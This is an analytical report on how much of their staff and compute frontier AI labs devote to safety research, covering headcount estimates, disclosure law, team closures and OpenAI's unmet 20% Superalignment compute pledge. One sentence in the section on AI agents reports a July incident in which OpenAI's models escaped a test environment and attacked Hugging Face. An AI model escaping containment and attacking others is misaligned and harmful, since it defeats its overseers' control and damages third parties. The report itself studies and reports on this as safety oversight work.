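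Companies could also disclose such a figure in a statement that Delaware law requires of public benefit corporations. At least every two years, these corporations must tell their shareholders how they have promoted their public purpose, including factual information based on standards that the board has chosen. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their boards could choose safety's share of research staff as one of the standards, but they are free to choose others that make the company look better.

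### Why popular spending ratios mislead

Without figures from the companies, people sometimes quote ratios of 100 to 1 or more between spending on AI and spending on safety. Such a ratio can come from dividing the whole industry's capital spending, mostly on data centres and their equipment, by charities' grants for safety research. The two amounts come from different organisations and pay for different things. The table uses invented figures to show how much this could affect the ratio. Each row adds one correction to the row above.

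| Calculation | AI spending | Safety spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry's capital spending against charitable grants | $300 billion | $0.2 billion | 1,500 to 1 |
| Add $3 billion that labs spend on their own safety work | $300 billion | $3.2 billion | 94 to 1 |
| Leave out the two-thirds of equipment that serves customers | $100 billion | $3.2 billion | 31 to 1 |
| Spread the cost of the equipment over five years | $20 billion | $3.2 billion | 6 to 1 |

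The ratio falls from 1,500 to 6 even though the amount of safety research stays the same. The last figure is also wrong, because it leaves out capabilities researchers' pay and the cost of using equipment from earlier years, both of which would raise it. The correction for the cost of serving customers would also be smaller for Anthropic, which spent less than a third of its compute bill on serving them. If the labs spent $0.3 billion on their own safety work instead of $3 billion, the last ratio would be 40 to 1.

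A high ratio of capabilities to safety spending may be roughly correct, but nobody can establish this from capital spending and grants, because the ratio depends heavily on what labs spend on safety internally, and they rarely publish that figure. Ratios based on grants are more useful for judging whether independent safety researchers have enough money compared with the industry they study.

### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

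In its surveys, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had a plan for keeping artificial general intelligence controllable, safe and beneficial. OpenAI mentioned in its answer that its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, had made an initial commitment of $25 billion. The money is for both health and curing disease and "technical solutions to AI resilience".

OpenAI's survey answers do not divide the $25 billion between medical research and AI resilience. Medical research may be an excellent use of the money, but it does not make AI systems easier to control. An even split would give AI resilience $12.5 billion, but there is no particular reason to assume one.

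AI resilience is also broader than technical safety research. In its response to Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, OpenAI added that the Foundation had promised to invest at least the first $1 billion within 12 months of March 2026, with resilience as a core focus. It said this would include independent testing, stronger industry standards and foundational safety research. As an example of work on standards, it linked to a new institute for young people's safety when using AI, which most people would call product safety. The first $1 billion is 4% of the commitment, and OpenAI's answer gives no date for the rest.

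The larger problem is that the Foundation's safety grants are not part of OpenAI's own research budget, so they should not count towards the lab's safety share. The grants could greatly increase the amount of safety research in the world while OpenAI's internal safety share stayed the same or fell. Anyone who adds them to the numerator should also add the Foundation's other spending to the denominator, and the result would then describe the two organisations together rather than the lab alone.

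The commitment still has some value. If even a tenth of it went to technical safety research, the field would receive $2.5 billion, and outside researchers may be able to study problems that a company would prefer to ignore. But its value depends on the grants the Foundation actually makes.

### What the law requires

Three recent sets of rules directly address the most powerful AI models, but none requires a company to publish the share of its resources that goes to safety.

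California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, use outside assessors, protect unreleased models from theft, and use internal governance to ensure these things are done. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. They do not have to disclose how many people or how much computing power they devote to this work, and they can redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets.

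New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that made it similar to California's SB 53. The act gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Like SB 53, it mainly covers safety frameworks and incidents, so it would do little to help compare investment in safety with investment in capabilities.

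The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. One measure requires a signatory's management to oversee the allocation of appropriate resources to the people responsible for managing systemic risks, the large-scale risks from the most capable models. It lists human, financial and computational resources, as well as access to information. These are largely the inputs a safety share would count.

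But the measure does not quantify "appropriate" or require signatories to publish what they allocate. It also concerns risk management for particular models, so a company might satisfy it without doing any long-term alignment research. The measure may be mainly useful to regulators. The European Commission can request information from providers of general-purpose models, and it could ask signatories how many staff and how much compute they judged appropriate.

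SB 53 could also make a voluntary promise more binding. Companies must follow their published frameworks, so a lab that wrote a minimum safety share into its framework and then fell short would risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The lab could still change the framework, but it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company with a compute bill in the billions would not worry about a penalty of this size, but it might worry about having to explain publicly why it had cut the minimum.

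### Why companies stay silent

One plausible reason companies don't publish these figures is commercial secrecy, which Z.ai cited in the summer of 2025. Competitors could learn from a detailed breakdown of staff or compute that, for example, a lab had moved 200 people to a new kind of training. This is a good reason not to publish a figure for every project, but a much weaker one for withholding an approximate total for all technical safety staff.

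The companies' behaviour suggests that such a number is not very sensitive. Z.ai gave one in the next survey, about six months after calling the matter confidential. OpenAI told the institute who leads its safety teams and what they work on, which would be more useful than a number to a rival trying to hire those people. It also gave some spending figures, including a $2 million budget for outside research on AI and mental health. Anthropic disclosed how it divides billions of dollars of compute between research and customers in a filing governed by securities law. It might not have volunteered this information otherwise, but it evidently thought that being able to sell shares was worth disclosing it.

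The second reason is that many people do both kinds of work, especially at a company like OpenAI that spreads its safety work across teams. This does make staff harder to classify, but a lab could publish a range. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers who work mainly on safety, 900 who work mainly on capabilities and 40 who do a substantial amount of both. The safety share is 9.6% if none of the 40 count and 13.5% if they all do. That range is narrow enough to show that the lab is far below one-third.

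Companies already make similar estimates for tax purposes. To claim the US tax credit for research, a company must estimate how much of its employees' time went to qualifying research. If an employee spent at least 80% of their time on it, the company can count all of their pay. A lab could use the same rule for safety, counting people who spend at least 80% of their time on it as full-time and others in proportion. The estimates would be rough, but tax authorities accept rough estimates when determining how much tax a company owes.

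Companies may also withhold numbers because publishing one mostly brings criticism, though none has given this reason. When xAI reported four people, it gave critics a figure to compare with the size of the company. OpenAI's list of teams sounds more impressive and is much harder to criticise, regardless of how large the teams are. An honest lab with a low safety share therefore has good reason not to publish it, and so does a lab with a fairly high share, if it expects criticism whenever the share falls.

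The wider record on transparency fits this explanation. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models and how they build them. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in the 2025 edition. Companies were especially secretive about training data, training compute and the effects of their models after release. The researchers changed many of the questions for 2025 and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, so the 18-point fall does not mean that the same companies became that much more secretive. Still, the scores do not show that disclosure improves by itself as the industry matures.

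The scores in 2025 ranged from 14 for xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney to 95 for IBM, which shows that a large company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were nearer the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little incentive to lead. The same could be true of safety staff. Naming the teams is enough to avoid looking negligent, and a lab that also disclosed how many people work on them would gain little unless its competitors had to do the same.

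## Counting safety staff

The labs rarely say how many people they have working on safety, so outsiders have tried to count them. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026) that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, reports her count of roughly 373 people working full-time on safety, or 3.4% of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

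Olson calls her count of 373 "a rough estimate", and according to Mentat she did not disclose how she counted or define a safety role. The 373 could include alignment researchers, people who attack models to find their weaknesses, content moderators and policy staff. Without a breakdown, readers can't tell how many would count under a narrow definition of safety.

### The companies behind the total

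Of the four companies, Mentat gives separate figures only for OpenAI (about 200 people) and xAI (two or three). The xAI figure is close to the company's own survey answer from summer 2025. If both figures are part of Olson's total, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have about 170 safety staff between them.

Calculating each company's safety share also requires its total staff. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), an anonymous blog post and therefore a weak source, puts OpenAI at about 4,500 employees and Anthropic at about 1,500. On these figures, OpenAI's safety share was 4.4%. Anthropic's was at most 11%, which assumes that it employed all 170 of the safety staff counted for it and Google DeepMind together. If it employed 100 of them, its share was 6.7%.

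Olson's conclusion that safety staff are a small part of the workforce is more reliable than the exact percentage. Even if Olson missed half of the safety staff, their true share would be only 6.8%.

Research staff would be a better denominator than all employees, but the labs don't readily disclose that number either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how its researchers use AI, gives many averages per researcher but not the number of researchers. It also uses "researcher" for anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. The table therefore shows what Olson's count would imply under different assumptions. The last column assumes that half of the 373 do research and the rest do other safety work, such as moderation or policy.

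| Research staff as share of employees | Number of research staff | Safety share if all 373 do research | Safety share if half do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,500 | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 2,750 | 13.6% | 6.8% |
| 10% | 1,100 | 33.9% | 17.0% |

The four companies together would reach one-third only if about one employee in ten did research and everyone in Olson's count was a researcher. So few researchers seems unlikely for Google DeepMind, which relies on the rest of Google to sell its models. A share between 3% and 14% is more plausible, but this range comes from the assumptions, not from data on research staff.

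The choice of denominator will matter more as the companies grow. Intelligibberish reports that OpenAI planned to have 8,000 employees by the end of 2026. To keep its safety share at 4.4%, it would need about 356 safety staff. Mentat describes the plan as accelerating "capability hiring", but according to Intelligibberish the new hires would also include salespeople and product staff. If OpenAI hired 3,000 salespeople and nobody else, its safety share would fall to 2.7% even though its research priorities hadn't changed.

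### Inferring team sizes from research

A much lower count comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post that estimates how many people work on AI safety worldwide. It finds about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in other work, such as policy and advocacy. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta together account for only 90 of the technical total.

The author's figures are self-described intuitive guesses, based on each organisation's team page, its staff on LinkedIn, its published work and the people associated with that work. For the large labs, the author also used research agendas. The count covers teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability. The table compares these figures with the others available for each company.

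| Company | Technical safety FTEs in the field growth analysis | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | Part of the 170 or so it shares with Google DeepMind in Olson's count |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 40 or more, according to a commenter |
| OpenAI | 15 | About 200, according to Mentat |
| Meta | 5 | Not in Olson's count |
| xAI | Not listed | 2–3, according to Mentat |

The two counts differ even on which lab has the most safety staff. OpenAI has fewer than either Anthropic or Google DeepMind in the field growth analysis, but more than the two combined in Olson's count. Growth between 2025 and March 2026 might explain part of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain a thirteenfold increase at OpenAI. Different definitions probably explain most of it, since a count of dedicated research teams would miss much of the safety work that OpenAI spreads across the company. Including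 the other 10 OpenAI staff whom the field growth analysis lists under governance still leaves a gap of about 175.

Several readers thought the author's figures for the labs were too low. One was surprised that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had so few technical safety researchers, and another put Google DeepMind's safety team at 40 or more. The author replied that the labs had been growing fast and that the estimates could be too low, and acknowledged that the method leaves out people who spend only part of their time on safety.

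Inferring safety staff from published research may also miss people who spend the year monitoring unreleased models or working on a project that fails. The method should therefore work best for labs that publish a lot. Anthropic may have ranked above OpenAI partly because outsiders can see more of its safety research.

Another commenter noticed that the post's estimates for past years were higher than those its author made in 2022. The commenter reasoned that if the author keeps discovering people who had been doing safety research for years, the current total is probably also too low, and the true number may be 50–100% higher. An increase of that size would raise the total for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from 85 to between 128 and 170, which is still less than half of Olson's figure for the same companies.

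But a different assumption about growth is another explanation for the upward revisions. In the 2022 estimates, each organisation started with one person and grew steadily. The new ones use each organisation's current size for every year, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. This raises the figures for earlier years even if the author has found no additional researchers.

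The same assumption makes the post's growth rate a poor guide to how labs' safety teams are changing. The post finds that the number of technical safety researchers grew by 21% a year. Since each organisation is assumed to stay the same size, all of this growth comes from new organisations. A lab that tripled its safety team would look the same in the data as one that kept its team unchanged. One commenter compared the 21% with growth of perhaps 30–40% a year among capabilities researchers. If the rates were 21% and 35%, a 10% share for safety researchers would fall to 7.4% in three years. Safety's share may be falling, but the post's data can't establish this for any lab.

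### Departures

News reports about safety researchers leaving are easier to find than staff counts. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI that April, told Fortune that about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained at the company. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) names eight of those who left, including the co-founder John Schulman. They followed Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team, set up to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people.

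If Kokotajlo's numbers are right, 47% of the group had left. He was no longer at OpenAI when many of them left, though he still had friends working on safety there. In its reply to Fortune, OpenAI defended its safety record in general terms and gave no number of its own.

Kokotajlo's figure also measures how many members of the original group stayed, not how many safety researchers OpenAI had. A company that loses 14 safety researchers and hires 14 others has the same headcount, although it has lost experience. If it hires 20, its safety team has grown. New hires rarely make the news, but researchers who resign with a public warning often do, so people who follow safety staffing through the press will tend to think it is shrinking.

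Turnover may also be high among AI company staff who don't work on safety. Losing 47% of the safety group would be a much stronger sign that OpenAI gave safety low priority if the company had lost 10% of its capabilities researchers over the same period than if it had lost 40%. Kokotajlo's account doesn't compare the two groups.

Safety staff who leave one lab can also join another. Schulman, who had led OpenAI's alignment work, went to Anthropic. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that he moved again the following February, to Thinking Machines, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's safety lead, also went there. Schulman's move to Anthropic reduced safety expertise at OpenAI but not across the frontier labs as a whole. The effect of the later moves depends on what he and Weng did at the startup.

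The reasons people give for leaving are often more informative than the number who leave. Leike, who led a safety team, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kokotajlo thought his colleagues were individually giving up as OpenAI concentrated on products, though he couldn't speak for all of them. He also described a chilling effect on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI. These are serious complaints from people with inside knowledge, but people who leave are more likely to be dissatisfied than those who stay.

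Anthropic has had similar departures. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers at both companies publicly quit within about a week in February 2026. One was Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team. According to Intelligibberish, he wrote in his resignation letter of "constant pressures to set aside what matters most". Such pressure can exist in a lab with a high share of safety staff, and a headcount would not reveal it.

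### When a team disappears

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024 and has since dissolved or reorganised several others. A company can close a team and continue its work elsewhere, though critics tend to treat each case as a cut to safety. Goldman reports, for example, that some of the remaining Superalignment researchers moved to teams where they could continue similar projects.

Suppose a lab closes a safety team of 20 people. If all of them continue the same research in other teams, the lab still has 20 full-time equivalents on that research. If eight move to product work and the other 12 spend half their time on their old projects, it has six, a 70% drop. An outsider who counts people on safety teams would record a fall from 20 to zero in both cases.

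The closure of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team in early 2026 shows how hard these cases are to interpret. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had transferred the team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Even if all seven had worked on safety and then stopped, OpenAI would have lost only about 3.5% of the roughly 200 safety staff in Olson's count.

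It isn't clear that Mission Alignment was a safety team. Platformer says OpenAI created it to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. Ropek's TechCrunch article, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026), described its purpose as making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". The website Ftrain quotes the same article as saying that the team communicated OpenAI's mission to the public and its own employees, so TechCrunch seems to have changed its description. If the team's job was communication, most definitions of technical safety research would exclude all seven of its members, and closing it would barely affect the share of OpenAI staff counted as working on safety.

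The Preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, was clearly doing safety work. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI preparedness team*, then added OpenAI's denial, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". Both sides agree that senior staff in separate teams now handle biological and cyber risks. OpenAI says the leaders of this work all report to its head of safety. Apparently nobody lost their job.

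A headcount would therefore show little or no change, but Constantin observes that no single team now has the whole picture. A central team can compare risks across subjects, and its leader can argue against a release with the support of people who don't depend on the product's success. A biology specialist in a larger research team may have less influence, even if they do the same tests as before.

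Safety and research staff can also reasonably be mixed, because safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model can find problems earlier and change how the training is done. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI put the two groups under one vice-president in July, when Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. In September, OpenAI wrote that it had moved safety work deeper into the development of its models. It is hard to judge from outside whether this helped safety researchers influence model training or made them more dependent on research deadlines.

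The merger makes safety staff harder to count, because an outsider can no longer start from a separate safety organisation's list of employees and has to know what each person does. A lab could show that it had moved safety work rather than cut it by publishing the full-time equivalents on each kind of work before and after the reorganisation.

### What job adverts reveal

Job adverts are one of the few sources on staffing that outsiders can collect without the labs' help. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), published by Epoch AI, examined open roles at the leading labs in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of the roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. The largest category at both was go-to-market, which covers sales and helping customers use the products. Its share of open roles had grown over the previous year from 17%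 to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

These figures reflect the companies' hiring plans rather than their current staff. Denain and Hutcheson warn that a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing or might not exist yet, and that one advert can lead to ten hires or none. Using the percentages to estimate current research staff would give implausible results. If 7% of OpenAI's 4,500 employees did research, it would have 315 researchers, and its roughly 200 safety staff would equal 63% of that number.

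The study has no separate category for safety. An interpretability job would presumably count as research, but safety jobs could also appear under engineering, security, policy or legal work, so the research category isn't an upper limit on safety hiring. It also doesn't show how many research jobs were for capabilities. The number of research listings is small, too. Denain and Hutcheson say that OpenAI's 21 chip development roles were 3% of its listings, which implies about 700 listings and roughly 50 research roles. Ten new adverts for alignment researchers would have changed the mix of research roles considerably.

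Epoch AI also keeps a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists the archive but doesn't mention a safety category, so measuring safety hiring would probably require sorting the postings by title and description. This would be worth doing because it could show whether safety's share of research staff is changing. If safety made up 10% of a lab's research staff but 20% of the new research roles it advertised over a year, that share would probably be rising, provided the lab filled safety roles and lost safety researchers at about the same rates as in its other research.

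Anyone using job adverts to compare safety and capabilities hiring would need to account for adverts that stay open for a long time. A lab might leave an advert for alignment researchers up for a year because it hires every suitable applicant, or because it isn't trying very hard to fill the job. Counting open adverts each day would give that advert much more weight than one for a capabilities job filled in two weeks. Counting each advert once would avoid this, but would undercount hires when one advert led to several.

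### AI agents and the meaning of a headcount

All these counts leave out research done by AI agents. OpenAI reported in September that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. Before June, there were fewer agent-workdays than human workdays.

OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has kept growing. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the median reached $2,400 a day in October, when a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. This fits Epoch AI's finding that OpenAI researchers' spending on agents was doubling roughly every month. OpenAI cautions that part of the increase may come from switching to more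 expensive models.

An agent-workday is not worth the same as a day of a researcher's time. Agents still need supervision, and in October they completed without human help only 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would hypothetically give up to keep their agents, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means six people with agents are worth about as much as ten without them.

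The safety share of staff would still be a fair guide to effort if safety and capabilities researchers used agents equally, but they may not. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers and 900 capabilities researchers, and uses 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday overall. The table adds human and agent workdays, treating them as equal for simplicity.

| Agent-workdays per safety researcher each day | Agent-workdays per capabilities researcher each day | Safety share of all workdays |
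|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 2% |
| 1 | 3.3 | 5% |
| 3.1 | 3.1 | 10% |
| 10 | 2.3 | 27% |

The safety share of staff is 10% in every row. If the lab gave most of its new computing power to capabilities teams, its staff figures would not show the change. They also would not show a decision to use thousands of agents for alignment research, which OpenAI gives as one reason for building an automated researcher.

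OpenAI's September report sorts agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It doesn't show how the agents' work divides between safety and capabilities. Writing code for an alignment experiment and writing code for training a stronger model would both come under building.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published in November 2026, includes a section on where researchers spend their time. EconoTimes reports that contributions to "Safety & Alignment", measured in workweeks, rose by 77% from January to September. This was the largest absolute increase of any research area OpenAI tracked. The company attributed it to new hires, people moving into safety work, and the aftermath of the July incident in which its models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It calls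 the measure a proxy for where researchers directed their effort, not a full count of hours.

This is closer to a trend in safety's share than anything in the companies' survey answers, but EconoTimes doesn't give the number of workweeks for safety or for all areas combined. Safety's share could have fallen even if safety had the largest absolute increase. For example, if safety grew from 100 to 177 workweeks while ten smaller areas each grew from 50 to 110, safety's share would have fallen from 16.7% to 13.9%. OpenAI could show whether the share rose if it published the totals. It could also publish how many agents each area used, since the tally covers only researchers' effort.

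The 77% increase also suggests that news about reorganisations can be a poor guide to whether a lab's safety work is growing. Over the same nine months, OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team, put safety and research under one vice-president and, according to the Financial Times, broke up the Preparedness team. By OpenAI's own measure, safety work still grew, although part of that growth was a response to a serious safety failure and may not last.

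## Compute promised to safety and compute delivered

Compute is even harder for outsiders to count than staff, but in one well-documented case a frontier lab said in advance how much of it would go to safety. In July 2023, OpenAI set up its Superalignment team and promised 20% of the compute it had then to the problem the team would work on. It closed the team ten months later, and people who worked there say they got far less. OpenAI says it is keeping the promise. Both could be right, because the promise can be read in ways that require very different amounts of compute, with the largest more than a hundred times the smallest.

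### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the team four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Existing alignment methods depend on people supervising the AI, and OpenAI expected them to fail once people could no longer judge what the AI was doing. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team.

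The plan could not succeed without a lot of compute. The team intended to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then use "vast amounts of compute" to run it at scale. To make the first such system trustworthy, the team would use AI to help judge answers that people find hard to check, search automatically for bad behaviour, and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

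The announcement words the pledge in two ways. In the first paragraph, OpenAI says it is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it pledges "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to solving superintelligence alignment. OpenAI called the new team its main bet in basic research but said it expected many teams to contribute.

"Secured to date" bases the pledge on the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement how much that was, or whether it included chips it had contracted for but not yet received. "Over the next four years" sets a deadline of July 2027 but no schedule.

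Many people took the pledge to be simpler and larger than it was. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and wrote of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds like a share of everything it would have until 2027. In 2026, Tech Brew described the pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. Leike also dropped the qualification when he said that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

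### What the team received

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the team's remaining roughly 25 people. According to Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, the company said it had folded them into its wider research organisation. CNN (2024) quotes Leike as saying that in its last months the team had been "sailing against the wind" and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". His statement is first-hand evidence, but it doesn't include a number.

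Four days later, Kahn (2024) gave a much more detailed account in Fortune, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said the team never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got its compute through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers could request more between reviews, but managers routinely rejected the team's requests. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

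Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then lost his influence when Altman returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. The team may have suffered mainly from losing its most powerful advocate if the five are right, but if the shortage was there from the beginning, OpenAI probably never planned its budget around the pledge.

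In a 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* (2026), four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it actually got 1–2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of that was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Team members believed that OpenAI was saving better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this.

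These reports agree, but they may draw on fewer than ten people, since the team was small and some sources may have spoken to both publications. Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and some may have had grievances. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions, and its public replies that summer addressed what the pledge covered rather than how much compute the team had received. It seems very likely that the team received far less than 20%, but the figure of 1–2% is less certain.

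Some evidence supports the other side. Someone who had talked to OpenAI employees wrote on an online forum that staff outside the team complained that the team had too much compute while they had too little. The same person had noticed team members describing their compute as a strategic asset, to have ready for when AI could do safety research. This account is second-hand and has no figures, so it deserves less weight than Leike's statement.

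The claim may still be true. Customers and large training runs use much of a lab's compute, so a team of 25 with 1–2% of the total could have more per person than many of its colleagues and still be unable to run the experiments it was set up to do. The complaints could also date from before the shortage got worse, or refer to compute the team expected to receive later.

### How OpenAI restated the pledge

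In a July 2024 letter, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). They asked for the percentage actually going to safety only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could answer yes without giving a number.

NDTV reported the reply from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Kwon wrote that OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise, which he described as 20% of the computing resources it "had secured" in 2023, over several years. He added that the promise had always applied to safety work throughout the company, not just to one team. Altman repeated this in a post on 1 August, which appears in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*. He promised at least 20% of "the computing resources" to "safety efforts across the entire company".

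OpenAI has a point about the team, since the longer version of the 2023 pledge was for solving superintelligence alignment, and OpenAI noted then that many teams would contribute. But the announcement doesn't support extending the pledge to all safety work. It described the new team's research as additional to existing work on misuse, bias, disinformation and the safety of products like ChatGPT. Under the 2024 version, compute for content filters could count towards a pledge originally made for superintelligence alignment.

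Altman's post also left out "secured to date". Taken literally, it committed OpenAI to devoting a fifth of all its compute to safety, far more than Kwon's letter, which kept that limit. The restatements broadened the definition of safety and made the total less clear, making it even harder to tell whether OpenAI was keeping the promise.

### Three readings of 20%

One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% for the first three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

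The differences become very large as a lab's compute grows. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in July 2023 and quadrupled it every year. On the fixed-block reading, safety gets 20 units throughout. On the spread reading, safety gets only one year's use of those 20 units, divided equally over four years, which is 5 units at any time. On the rolling reading, safety gets a fifth of whatever OpenAI has, so its 20 units become 80 after one year and 320 after two. The table shows safety's share of total compute.

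| Reading | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Over all four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed block | 20% | 5% | 1.25% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Spread over four years | 5% | 1.25% | 0.3% | 0.08% | 0.1% |
| Rolling share | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Over the four years, the rolling share requires about 46 times as much compute as the fixed block and 184 times as much as the spread version. The fixed block could be larger than the table suggests, because "secured" may have included contracts for future chips. If those contracts brought the total to four times the capacity running at the time, the block would be 20% of OpenAI's compute after one year and 5% after two.

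Quadrupling is a realistic assumption. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts the electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centres into an equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. It estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 20,000 chips, which would be 5% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024 and 1.2% at the end of 2025.

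These estimates also allow a rough test of the New Yorker's figure of 1–2%. When OpenAI closed the team after ten months, OpenAI's total compute would have been about 3.2 times its July 2023 level. The team's share of that total would have been 20% under a rolling share, 6.3% under a fixed block, and 1.6% under the spread version, which is in the middle of the reported range. If the 1–2% is an average over the team's whole life, it is lower than even the spread version's average of about 2.7%.

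OpenAI could therefore have given the team 1–2% and still have been on course to keep the pledge as written. Murati's reported remark that the commitment had never been realistic counts against this defence. Giving a team 1.6% of the company's compute is realistic, so she presumably understood the pledge as something much bigger, as the team did. Leike told the New Yorker that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool", and it would hardly have kept researchers at OpenAI if they had expected 1.6%.

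The deadline is still seven months away, and the pledge as written is now easy to keep. Even the fixed block, based on capacity at the end of 2023, is only 20,000 chips for four years. OpenAI could provide the same compute by using 4.7% of its end-2025 capacity for one year. Under the broad definition of safety in Altman's post, it has probably done so already, which would satisfy the wording but be weak evidence of OpenAI's priorities.

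Holding back safety compute until later can be sensible. The Superalignment plan needed most of its compute after the team had built an automated researcher, so using it all in the first year would have been wasteful. But this is a reason to promise a rolling share of compute rather than a fixed amount, because a fixed amount covers a smaller fraction of a frontier-scale experiment each year. By 2027, the amount set in 2023 would be far too small for the work that was meant to justify the delay.

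In Gan's economic model, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces later danger, which is a reason to start early. Under the model's main timing assumptions, the best plans that divert compute from customers to safety do so early. Gan also finds that committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside, unless that research also advances capabilities. So uncertainty about what alignment research would achieve was not a strong reason to avoid a firm schedule.

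### What the rest of the compute does

A lab uses compute to serve customers, to train the models it releases, and to do a large amount of other research, including running small-scale experiments, generating artificial training data and training models it never releases. So if safety gets 2% of a lab's compute, the other 98% does not all go into training the next model.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how R&D compute is split between the final training of released models and everything else. Their estimate for OpenAI comes from earlier work by Epoch AI, which published the article. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, they took R&D compute spending from the companies' IPO filings. They then estimated the number of calculations used to train each company's models and converted it into dollars using assumptions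 about chip speed, utilization and hourly rental price.

| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
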